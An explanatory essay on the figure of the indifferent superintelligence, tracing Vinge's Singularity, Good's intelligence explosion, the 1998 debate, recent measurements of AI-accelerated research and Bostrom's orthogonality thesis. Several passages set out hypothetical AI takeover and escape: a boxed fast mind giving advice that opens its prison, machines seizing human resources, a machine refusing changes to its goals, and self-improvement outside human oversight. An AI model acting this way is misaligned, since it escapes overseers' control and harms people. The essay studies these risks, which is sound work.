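# Superintelligent AI indifferent to human welfare: science fiction, futurist writing and the arguments they began

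## What the picture of an indifferent superintelligence claims

Superintelligent AI that does not care about people is a recurring figure in science fiction and in writing about the future. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every kind of thinking. An indifferent one neither wishes people harm nor values their welfare for its own sake. The physicist Stephen Hawking illustrated the idea with a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill. The person in charge need not hate ants for the ants to drown. In the stories and essays, such machines usually either leave to pursue their own business or take over the land, energy and materials that people live on.

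The best-known thinking machines in fiction are malicious, controlling or benevolent rather than indifferent. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military computer called AM kills nearly everyone out of hatred for its makers and keeps five people alive to torture them. The defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) rules people for their supposed good, seizing control of the world to prevent war and killing to enforce obedience. The SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* entry describes John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), in which a kindly machine says goodbye to humanity because people would stagnate if they kept living off its generosity. The standard example of indifference is Stanisław Lem's Golem XIV, a military supercomputer that prefers philosophy to strategy and eventually stops talking to anyone.

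A machine's attitude does not determine what happens to people. Campbell's machine and Lem's both withdraw, the first because it cares about people and the second because they don't interest it. AM hates human beings but has a use for them, which is why five are still alive. An indifferent machine would have no reason to keep those five alive and no particular wish to kill the rest. The categories also overlap. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *AI* entry, Colossus soon has more sympathy for its Soviet counterpart than for humanity, so a machine with orders to protect people can still care rather little about them. The obvious remedies for the other cases don't work on indifference. People might avoid giving a hateful machine a grievance, or word the instructions of a machine like Colossus more carefully, but an indifferent machine has no quarrel with anyone and may have understood its instructions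 correctly.

### Vinge's Singularity

Much of the modern picture goes back to Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. In January 1983 the magazine *Omni* published a short column by Vinge, who calls it a "first in-print fling" at the subject in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the key passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point nobody could see past, much like the centre of a black hole. The comparison borrows the term "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a point at which an equation runs off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results, as the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry explains. Vinge was worried partly as a novelist, because a writer who wanted to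 set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold technology back far enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium. The essay gives four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and outthink us. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman themselves. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. All but the biological route depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

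Vinge expected runaway progress once any of these routes succeeds. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that runs such trials faster still would outpace us in a similar way, and would use some of its ability to create even more intelligent successors in less time. The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress in this way and earlier methods of predicting the future fail.

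The mathematician I. J. Good had already described this runaway and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought Good had passed over its worst consequence, that such a machine would not be our tool any more than we are the tools of rabbits or robins.

Much of the later picture rests on that remark, but it proves less than it suggests. It implies that the machine would not serve us, but leaves open whether the machine would ignore us, farm us, wipe us out or put us in a nature reserve, all of which people do to animals. The comparison is also inexact because rabbits had no say in how humans turned out. Vinge conceded this difference later in the same essay, writing that "we are the initiators", with some freedom to set the conditions from which the process starts.

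Vinge also saw danger in the ways of reaching superintelligence by enhancing people, which the essay calls intelligence amplification. He had hoped that these would prove safer, but he lost that hope because enhanced humans would carry millions of years of evolved rivalry with them. A mind that engineers made from scratch might turn out more benign than one with "fang and talon" at its core.

The word "singularity" has since come into wide use, and its meaning has loosened. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have said much the same. In October Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, published a speech to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund with the same message in *Import AI 477*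 (Clark, 2026). He quoted Vinge's essay but used the term in a milder sense, to mean AI systems that speed up science until humans struggle to keep pace. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book made the word famous, meant a future in which people merge with their computers.

Vinge's own condition was stricter, because it required a superhuman intellect behind the progress. Without one, he wrote, fast technical progress would bring only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He therefore distinguished his idea from an earlier remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in history but seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), adds a different test. AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and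 Jackson thinks it does neither yet. The dispute over the date matters less here, because the speed at which AI advances science does not determine what the machines pursue or whether they take people into account.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. One, which he called weak superhumanity, is a mind like ours that runs faster. Vinge argued that even this would be hard to contain. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Given some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though it would experience those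 weeks as tens of thousands of years.

Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, and speed alone does not produce it. Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He admitted that it is hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but suggested that it could communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, copy parts of itself and merge them with parts of others, and expand or shrink its self-awareness to suit the problem. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind, when the strong kind is the better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

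A human mind running a million times faster would still have human attachments and grudges, so a machine of that kind might well care about people, at least at first. We cannot presume that a strongly superhuman mind would care about people, or that it would be indifferent to them, because we cannot say what such a mind would be like. A writer who accepts Vinge's claim that such a mind is unknowable therefore needs a separate argument to predict how it will treat people.

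### Transcendence

In science fiction, transcendence is the passage into a state of mind or existence that ordinary humans cannot follow or understand. The SF Encyclopedia's *Transcendence* entry calls it a "wildcard symbol" for whatever comes after the Singularity. Since no author can write what no human could understand, writers tend to show it from the outside. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) shows a mass exit of humanity into computers through characters who stay more or less human. In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a man owned or operated by a transcendent being can become a believable character only after he loses the connection.

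Stories differ on who transcends. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) and Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), humanity does. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few travellers skip the crucial years in suspended time and find the rest of the human race gone, apparently into transcendence, though Vinge wrote in an afterword that such a clean disappearance was very unlikely. In Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), the Eschaton is an AI that transcended long before the story opens, while people remained human. The picture of the indifferent superintelligence needs this last arrangement, in which machines transcend without us.

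Vinge doubted that even a human who became superintelligent would still care about the person they had been. The 1993 essay argues that an immortal mind has to grow, because one that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up repeating itself like a tape loop. Vinge asked how much "fellow-feeling" the grown mind could still have for the person it began as. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview in Wired, Vinge told the journalist Kevin Kelly that a Kelly a million times larger would resemble the present one about as much as Kelly resembled a fertilised egg. Vinge said this was beginning to sound like death, and Kelly replied that it sounded like birth. If a person's own successor might feel so little kinship, a machine with no human past has even less basis for it. But a mind can care about beings unlike itself, as people care about dogs.

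### The chain of claims

Taken apart, the picture consists of five claims.

1. Machine ability runs away from ours. Once machines can do the work of improving machines, they pull too far ahead, too fast, for people to keep control of them.
2. Greater intelligence does not bring concern for people. Philosophers call the general form of this claim the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a final goal being what an agent wants for its own sake.
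3. The machines then leave, or take what people live on. The case for taking usually relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as survival and resources.
4. Nothing gives them enough reason to spare us. Even without any fondness for people, a machine might find us useful, or be wary of harming us, or find that leaving us alone costs it next to nothing. The claim is that no such reason is strong enough.
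5. Competition stops humans from holding back. People who see the danger build the machines anyway, because a rival will if they do not.

Vinge argued at length for only two of these, the runaway and the competition. The 1993 essay claims that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic edge. A law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Vinge thought the same pressure would work against safety rules built into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and buyers and governments would prefer the abler model. Vinge also described how the runaway could fail to happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, the hardware of the early 1990s might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Progress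 in chips would then level off in the early 2000s, once the design work grew too complex to automate, and the runaway would never begin.

The essay gives much less support for the middle of the chain. For the lack of concern, it offers the comparison with animals and the question about fellow-feeling. It calls physical extinction "one possibility" but does not explain how it would happen. Vinge seems to have been more frightened by an outcome in which minds of roughly human ability survive as components of larger ones, some of them only processing signals. As a reason to spare us, Vinge mentions Good's rule, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", but concedes that most friends did not believe in it because the benefit of following it is so hard to state.

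The argument has two possible conclusions, which depend on different sets of claims. The conclusion that humanity is destroyed requires all five claims, with the third in its harsher form. Without runaway growth in machine ability, people could resist the machines or switch them off. Machines that cared about us would provide for us, and machines with a good enough selfish reason would leave us room. Machines that simply left would not starve anyone. If people can hold back from building such machines, the danger is real but avoidable. Without the claim about competition, then, the argument shows what would happen if someone built them, but not whether anyone will.

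The probability that every step in this argument holds is the chance of the runaway, times the chance that concern is missing given the runaway, and so on down the list. For example, if each of five steps has a probability of 80 per cent, the product is about 33 per cent; at 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. So a reader can find every claim likely and still think the conclusion less likely than not. This calculation leaves out other possible disasters, such as a malicious machine or a human war with AI weapons, which would add to the overall risk.

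The conclusion that humanity is left behind requires much less. If "left behind" means only that people are no longer the most capable minds on Earth, the argument needs just the runaway, plus competition to show that this will actually happen. Vinge's phrase "the end of the human era" often means only this. In the 1995 interview that Elon University quotes, the closest analogy is the rise of humans within the animal kingdom, which most animals survived. If "left behind" means that the machines go away, the argument also needs the milder half of the third claim. Indifference could explain their departure but isn't required, since Campbell's machine leaves out of kindness. The argument also doesn't need the claim that nothing gives the machines reason to spare us, because a machine that leaves without taking anything we need has already spared us.

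Competition creates another difference between the two endings. If one machine leaves, people will still know how to build another, and the rivalry that produced the first will push them to do it. Humanity ends up merely left behind only if every later machine also leaves or people stop building them. A single machine that stays and takes the resources people need is enough to destroy humanity, provided that no other machine or group of people can stop it.

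## Runaway self-improvement and the limits of prediction

Vinge's Singularity combined two claims that later writers often separate: that machine intelligence will explode once machines can improve machines, and that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards. The philosopher David Chalmers keeps only the first claim in *The Singularity*, where his definition of a singularity doesn't require the result to be unpredictable. The picture of the indifferent superintelligence depends on the explosion, because people could probably keep control of machines that improved slowly. The claim about unpredictability weakens that picture more than it supports it.

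### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's arithmetic

I. J. Good, a British codebreaker during the Second World War, argued for an intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same, leaving human intelligence far behind. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good called such a machine the "last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

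The argument gives a reason to think that each machine could design a better one, but no reason to think that the improvements will stay large. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than the one before it, but none is ever a quarter better than the first. Good's definition also compares the machine with a single person, whereas thousands of people design computers together. A machine could outdo any one engineer and still fall short of the industry, at least until someone made enough copies of it.

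Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, put numbers to the idea in a 1996 essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He began with the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years. Suppose that AI systems as able as humans take over the research, and that they run on the computers they are improving. A doubling still takes two years of work, but after the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast and get through two years of work in one. The next doubling takes half a year, and the one after that three months. The total time is

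2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Each step takes half of the remaining time, so the total approaches four years but never exceeds it. After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times faster than at the start, and the infinitely many remaining doublings all occur in the last day and a half or so.

The infinity is an artefact of the model, which would require the twentieth doubling to take about two minutes, including the time needed to manufacture the new chips. Vinge also denied that a technological singularity makes anything infinite. The important question is how far the growth gets before something stops it. That depends mostly on whether every doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, as the arithmetic implicitly assumes.

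A more general equation leaves that assumption open:

dI/dt = k·I^r

I is the machines' ability, and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and ability in the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, as with compound interest. If r is below 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky's schedule is the case r = 2. Machines that are twice as able improve four times as fast, but their next doubling requires twice as much improvement, so it takes half the time.

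Even above 1, the exact value of r strongly affects the speed of the process. If the first doubling takes two years, the infinite series of doublings takes four years at r = 2, just under seven years at r = 1.5, and about thirty years at r = 1.1. People might therefore have decades to respond to a mathematically explosive process. A value below 1 could still lead to superintelligence, since ability still grows without limit.

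Intelligence, I, also has no agreed unit, and the value of r depends on the unit chosen. If computing speed grows exponentially and every tenfold increase adds one point to an ability score, the score rises at a steady rate and shows no explosion. People who try to estimate r today therefore measure something more definite, usually the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

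### The 1998 debate

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen of them sent comments, but Good, who was also invited, did not. Vinge answered the comments, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would take humans beyond their present limits.

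Hanson's own comment challenged the assumption behind arithmetic like Yudkowsky's, that improvement doesn't get harder. He described an engineer whose only job is to make itself 1 per cent smarter, over and over. If the job never gets harder, the engineer finishes each round sooner than the last and becomes infinitely intelligent in a finite time. But people tend to find the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers get better with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without the rise speeding up. Computers had made chip designers much more capable, but chips had not improved any faster, because designing them had also become harder.

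Hanson was arguing for a low value of r in the equation. His best example is chip design, because engineers use each generation of chips to help make the next. But people still did much of the thinking at human speed while their tools got faster, and Yudkowsky's calculation starts only when machines do all of it. The history of chips is good evidence that improvements get harder, but it doesn't settle whether they would get harder faster than machine researchers got better.

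Hanson also objected on economic grounds that cheaper thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production, which raises the world's output once but gives no reason to expect faster growth afterward. In a follow-up message to the list, he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginable to us over a billion years, and asked why Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. As far as he could tell, Vinge's argument was that progress speeds up when processors do. Hanson countered that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that over the past century the pace of progress had hardly changed even though computers had become vastly faster.

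Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might make little difference until their combined thinking power rivalled humanity's, but would make a great deal of difference after that. Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge meant. It would still be roughly ten times the world economy's normal growth rate. Earlier the same year, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had modelled economic growth since 10,000 BC and estimated that a shift to a much faster kind of growth was about a century and a half away.

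Max More, a philosopher and a leading figure among the Extropians, was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that anything dramatic would follow straight away. Vinge himself had said that running a dog's mind faster would not make it clever, and More thought that a human-level mind running very fast would likewise still be a human-level mind. Plenty of human-level minds already study intelligence, and they have not found out how to build a better one. A fast machine would still have to wait for the results of its experiments, and to change the world it would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity" and thought that the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it might take years, decades or even centuries.

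The comparison with human scientists is weaker than it looks, because a cognitive scientist cannot edit her own brain or make a million copies of her best colleague. As More conceded, millions of fast minds working together would bring swift improvements, and copying is how one would get them. His remarks about experiments and money are stronger, because more thinking does not supply either.

Vinge conceded a good deal in his replies. His replies on speed mostly repeated his analogy with evolution. Hanson had hoped for an analysis he could test, and eventually gave up. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how quickly those changes would happen.

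Vinge offered More a scenario, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the runaway never happens. The name refers to Murphy's Law, that whatever can go wrong will, and Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward more components on a chip. Under the Counterpoint, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Making computers a million times more powerful would then help only twice as much as making them a thousand times more powerful, and exponential progress in chips would bring only slow, steady progress in what the chips can do. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, but he suggested a way to tell. If programmers went on building large systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems came from non-deterministic methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was probably coming.

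By that test the Singularity is on its way, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train on data rather than program line by line. The test is only a rough guide, since a trained system can run into diminishing returns as easily as an engineered one. In the open discussion, Vinge ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome. He thought the next most likely was no Singularity, because people would fail to manage complexity. He hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be much safer.

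### AI systems that speed up AI research

In 1998 both sides had to argue from analogies with schools, chips and evolution, because machines did little AI research. AI systems now do enough of it for outsiders to try to measure the effect.

The most direct attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Anthropic gave it unusual access. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. In a commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,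 Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. This conclusion bears directly on Hanson's objection.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Still, METR saw the evidence and stood by its conclusions, so those conclusions are better grounded than anything either side had in 1998.

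Figures from OpenAI also show a recent acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's results for 13 models released since 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. On a test set taken from OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The cause can't be determined from these figures. It could be AI systems doing research, larger training runs or better data. Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of what models can do. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

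A lower estimate from earlier in 2026 shows how a large speed-up in one kind of work can produce a smaller one overall. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 times, but the speed-up in AI progress as a whole at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of the human work that goes into better algorithms, which also require computing power for experiments. Algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. This is a numerical version of More's objection. METR's later figure is much higher. Some of the difference may reflect improvements in AI systems in the meantime, and some probably comes from the way the estimates were made.

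Judgement may be another bottleneck. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested AI systems on skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI systems, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. That is much harder for a skill such as choosing a new research direction, where it may take a long time to find out whether the choice was good, and the answer may never be clear.

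If machines take over only the checkable part of research, the part left to people limits how fast research can go. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their own pace, research can never go more than ten times as fast as before, however fast the machines become. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, but Yudkowsky's series, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, requires machines to do all of the work.

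### Estimates of r

If they do, whether an explosion follows depends on whether improvements get harder faster than the machines get better. Some researchers have tried to estimate this. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common method, which divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how quickly the computation needed for a given result shrinks) by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. A ratio above 1 means that 1 per cent more research yields more than 1 per cent more efficiency. When AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, 1 per cent more efficiency amounts to 1 per cent more researchers, so each percentage gain leads to a larger one.

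Davidson also calls this ratio r, and in a simple model it is the exponent in the growth equation. Suppose that efficiency rises as the r-th power of accumulated research, E, and that research proceeds at a pace proportional to efficiency. Then dE/dt = k·E^r, which is the same equation with research in place of ability. In Davidson's curves, progress shoots upward five to eight months after AI takes over the research if r is above 1, even without new chips, and fizzles out if r is below 1.

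Estimates of this ratio may be too high because companies found their recent improvements while also buying much more computing power, and many new algorithms work better at larger scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique makes small training runs only 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones 4 times as efficient. A company that discovered the technique and then scaled up a thousandfold would credit its researchers with a fourfold gain. In an explosion driven by software alone, the company would hardly scale up, so the same technique would make its training only 1.1 times as efficient.

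In another of his invented examples, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have improved about 3.3 times. The company then runs its 2026 algorithms with the 2025 amount of computing power and finds that the old algorithms could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a gain of only 2.5 times. Because growth rates are logarithmic, this correction lowers the estimated rate by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 for r would fall to about 0.9, changing the prediction from an explosion to a fizzle.

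Davidson thinks the actual correction is small, because he believes AI companies measure their progress every few months, and computing power grows too little in that time to distort the result much. But he is guessing about the companies' internal practice, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. Until they do, outsiders cannot say with much confidence whether the ratio is above or below 1.

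People inside AI companies take runaway self-improvement seriously. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly without human oversight, because it is still uncertain how far they will pursue what people intend. He was answering a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

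### Vinge's dates

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left. Good's guess of the twentieth century was wrong, and Hanson's historical trend points to about 2150. Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Until recently, even the member of the group who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

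If the new forecast is right, Vinge's window may prove the best of these guesses, although an automated AI researcher is not yet a mind that outdoes people in nearly every kind of thinking. He would have been right partly by luck, because he based the window largely on hardware improving steadily, whereas *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that most of today's progress comes from better algorithms.

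A speed-up in research becomes an explosion only if it keeps growing as the machines improve, and METR's estimate covers too short a period to show whether it will. If research stays at double its earlier pace, Hanson's picture of a single jump fits well. The critics of 1998 look too relaxed about the timing, though. They expected obstacles to appear as machines took on more of the work, and so far METR has seen none that would stop the acceleration.

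### The opaque wall

Vinge's claim about the limits of prediction came partly from writing science fiction. In 1993 he wrote that writers of carefully extrapolated science fiction felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place incomprehensible beings millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations led to such beings within decades. Hanson paraphrased Vinge as claiming that posthumans, the superhuman minds that come after us, are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

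Hanson thought the goldfish was a poor analogy. A goldfish can't understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract understanding, not because people are some number of steps above it on a single ladder of intelligence. Humans have general language and can describe kinds of minds that we don't have, and we already have sciences that study how minds work. Groups of people can also do things that no single member understands, so humanity need not be limited to what one person can understand. Hanson thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than becoming impossible to predict past a certain point.

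Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, compared the gap between us and a superhuman mind to that between two computers with different speeds and amounts of memory. The slower machine can run the same programs, given enough time and storage. But a person who needed ten thousand years to follow a plan that a machine carries out in an afternoon could understand it in principle and still be no better able to do anything about it.

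Other participants looked for things we could know without following the machine's thoughts. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to the laws of physics, which, as far as anyone can tell, would stop a superintelligence from signalling faster than light or copying unknown quantum states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that some of its behaviour would be predictable from its values, since its technology would let it make the world fit them. The people who build the first superintelligence might be able to choose those values. Bostrom also noted that the claim of unpredictability is a strong one. If nothing could be known about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have any reason to try to steer the outcome.

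Finney explored what follows from the comparison with lower animals. Insects do not understand people, and may not understand anything, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that includes people. A butterfly avoids large animals, which amounts to a correct prediction about people, since they sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do well around people without understanding what houses are for. Perhaps people could likewise predict the few things about a superintelligence that matter to them, even if the rest of its life remained a mystery.

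This is a good answer to the claim that we could know nothing, but it is less comforting than it seems. Natural selection produced insects' rules about large animals over many generations, by killing the insects that had worse ones. The rules also fail when people do something new. A butterfly has no instinct to avoid insecticide or the ploughing of its meadow, which are among the human actions that matter to it most. Unlike insects, people facing a superintelligence could reason, but they would not have thousands of generations to learn from their mistakes.

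Vinge also conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and made a milder claim instead, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past. His intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he had come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human being. Most human thought is unconscious, and a superhuman mind might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose conscious decisions rest on an immense amount of unconscious work. Hanson accepted the milder claim, but thought the word "unknowable" did harm because it stopped clever people from thinking about the subject. Vinge agreed that people ought to speculate, and wrote that doing so was "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow enough for them to influence it.

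### What unknowability does to the claim of indifference

Writers of stories and essays contradict themselves if they describe superhuman machines as beyond all human comprehension and then say that the machines will not care what happens to us. Indifference is a fact about what a mind wants, so if we can know nothing about such a mind, we cannot know whether it will love people, hate them or be indifferent to them. Vinge mostly avoided this contradiction by offering analogies and possibilities instead of predictions.

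People might be unable to follow a superintelligence's plans and yet be fairly sure that the plans will succeed. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster, but can still predict who will win. That prediction works only because everyone knows the grandmaster is trying to win. It would be unreliable if the grandmaster were secretly trying to lose, or to make patterns with the pawns. So the analogy can defend the prediction that a superintelligence would be indifferent to human welfare only for someone who already has a view about its goals.

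Another argument is that a mind could want a great many things, very few of which involve human welfare, so a mind we know nothing about will most likely not care about us. This treats all possible goals as equally likely, which nobody has shown to be true. Engineers choose what to train a machine for, even if they do not always get it, and the training material comes overwhelmingly from people. Whether this makes concern for humans more likely is disputed, but anyone who argues about how such minds acquire their goals has given up the claim that they are unknowable.

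Someone who holds that we cannot know what a superintelligence would want also cannot promise that it will be wise and therefore kind, or that it will lose interest in us and leave. Nor does ignorance about its goals make the risk small. If a mind had the power to take the resources people need to live, and we knew nothing about its goals, it would be reckless to build it without some positive reason to expect good treatment.

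## Why greater intelligence need not bring concern for people

In the 1998 debate, Bostrom suggested that people could predict much of what a superintelligence would do from the values its builders gave it. Such predictions would fail if a sufficiently intelligent machine replaced those values with better ones. In a parenthesis, Bostrom called it a mistake to think that a being will "revolt" and choose some "worthy" goal as soon as it is intelligent enough. Many people expect such a revolt because they feel that a mind that outthinks every philosopher would hardly devote itself to something pointless. Bostrom thought this tendency would at most be a fact about human psychology, and he was not sure it was even that. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it is hard to imagine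 why anyone would build one.

A superintelligence indifferent to people is a danger only if someone might build one. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) explained that a well-meaning team of programmers might do so by making a big mistake in designing its goals. In his example, the superintelligence wants only to manufacture paperclips, and it converts the Earth and then more and more of space into factories for them. It has no grievance against people, who matter to it only as material or as obstacles.

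The programmers made a mistake in choosing the machine's goal, but the machine has no reason to see it as one, because it judges any change to its goals by what it wants now. If it wanted to protect forests instead, it would make fewer paperclips, so the change looks like a bad idea. Bostrom used the same reasoning to argue that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately get rid of its friendliness, just as a friend who really cares about you does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. If the argument works, a machine's first goals matter enormously, whether they are good or bad.

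Bostrom restricted the argument to a machine with a clearly identified top goal. He granted that it need not apply to human beings, who have competing drives and ideals and may have no top goal at all. The argument may not apply to every machine either. A programmer can write a goal into a conventional program, but a neural network that learns from data may well develop competing tendencies, as people do.

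### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named this idea the orthogonality thesis. He held that a mind could "in principle" pursue "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it was. Orthogonal means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position along one axis does not limit its position along the other. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph represents a possible mind. These include highly intelligent minds whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi forever or to count the grains of sand on a particular beach.

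Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. The thesis is not very surprising under that definition. A chess program searches for moves that lead to checkmate, but a programmer could change its goal so that it searched just as well for ways to lose its queen.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The words "in principle" are a more important qualification. Bostrom explained in a note that he meant logical possibility, and that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including respect for human beings. The thesis therefore assigns no probabilities, and some combinations of intelligence and goals could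 be much more likely than others, just as breeders who want gentle dogs mostly get them even though a dog of any size can in principle have any temperament.

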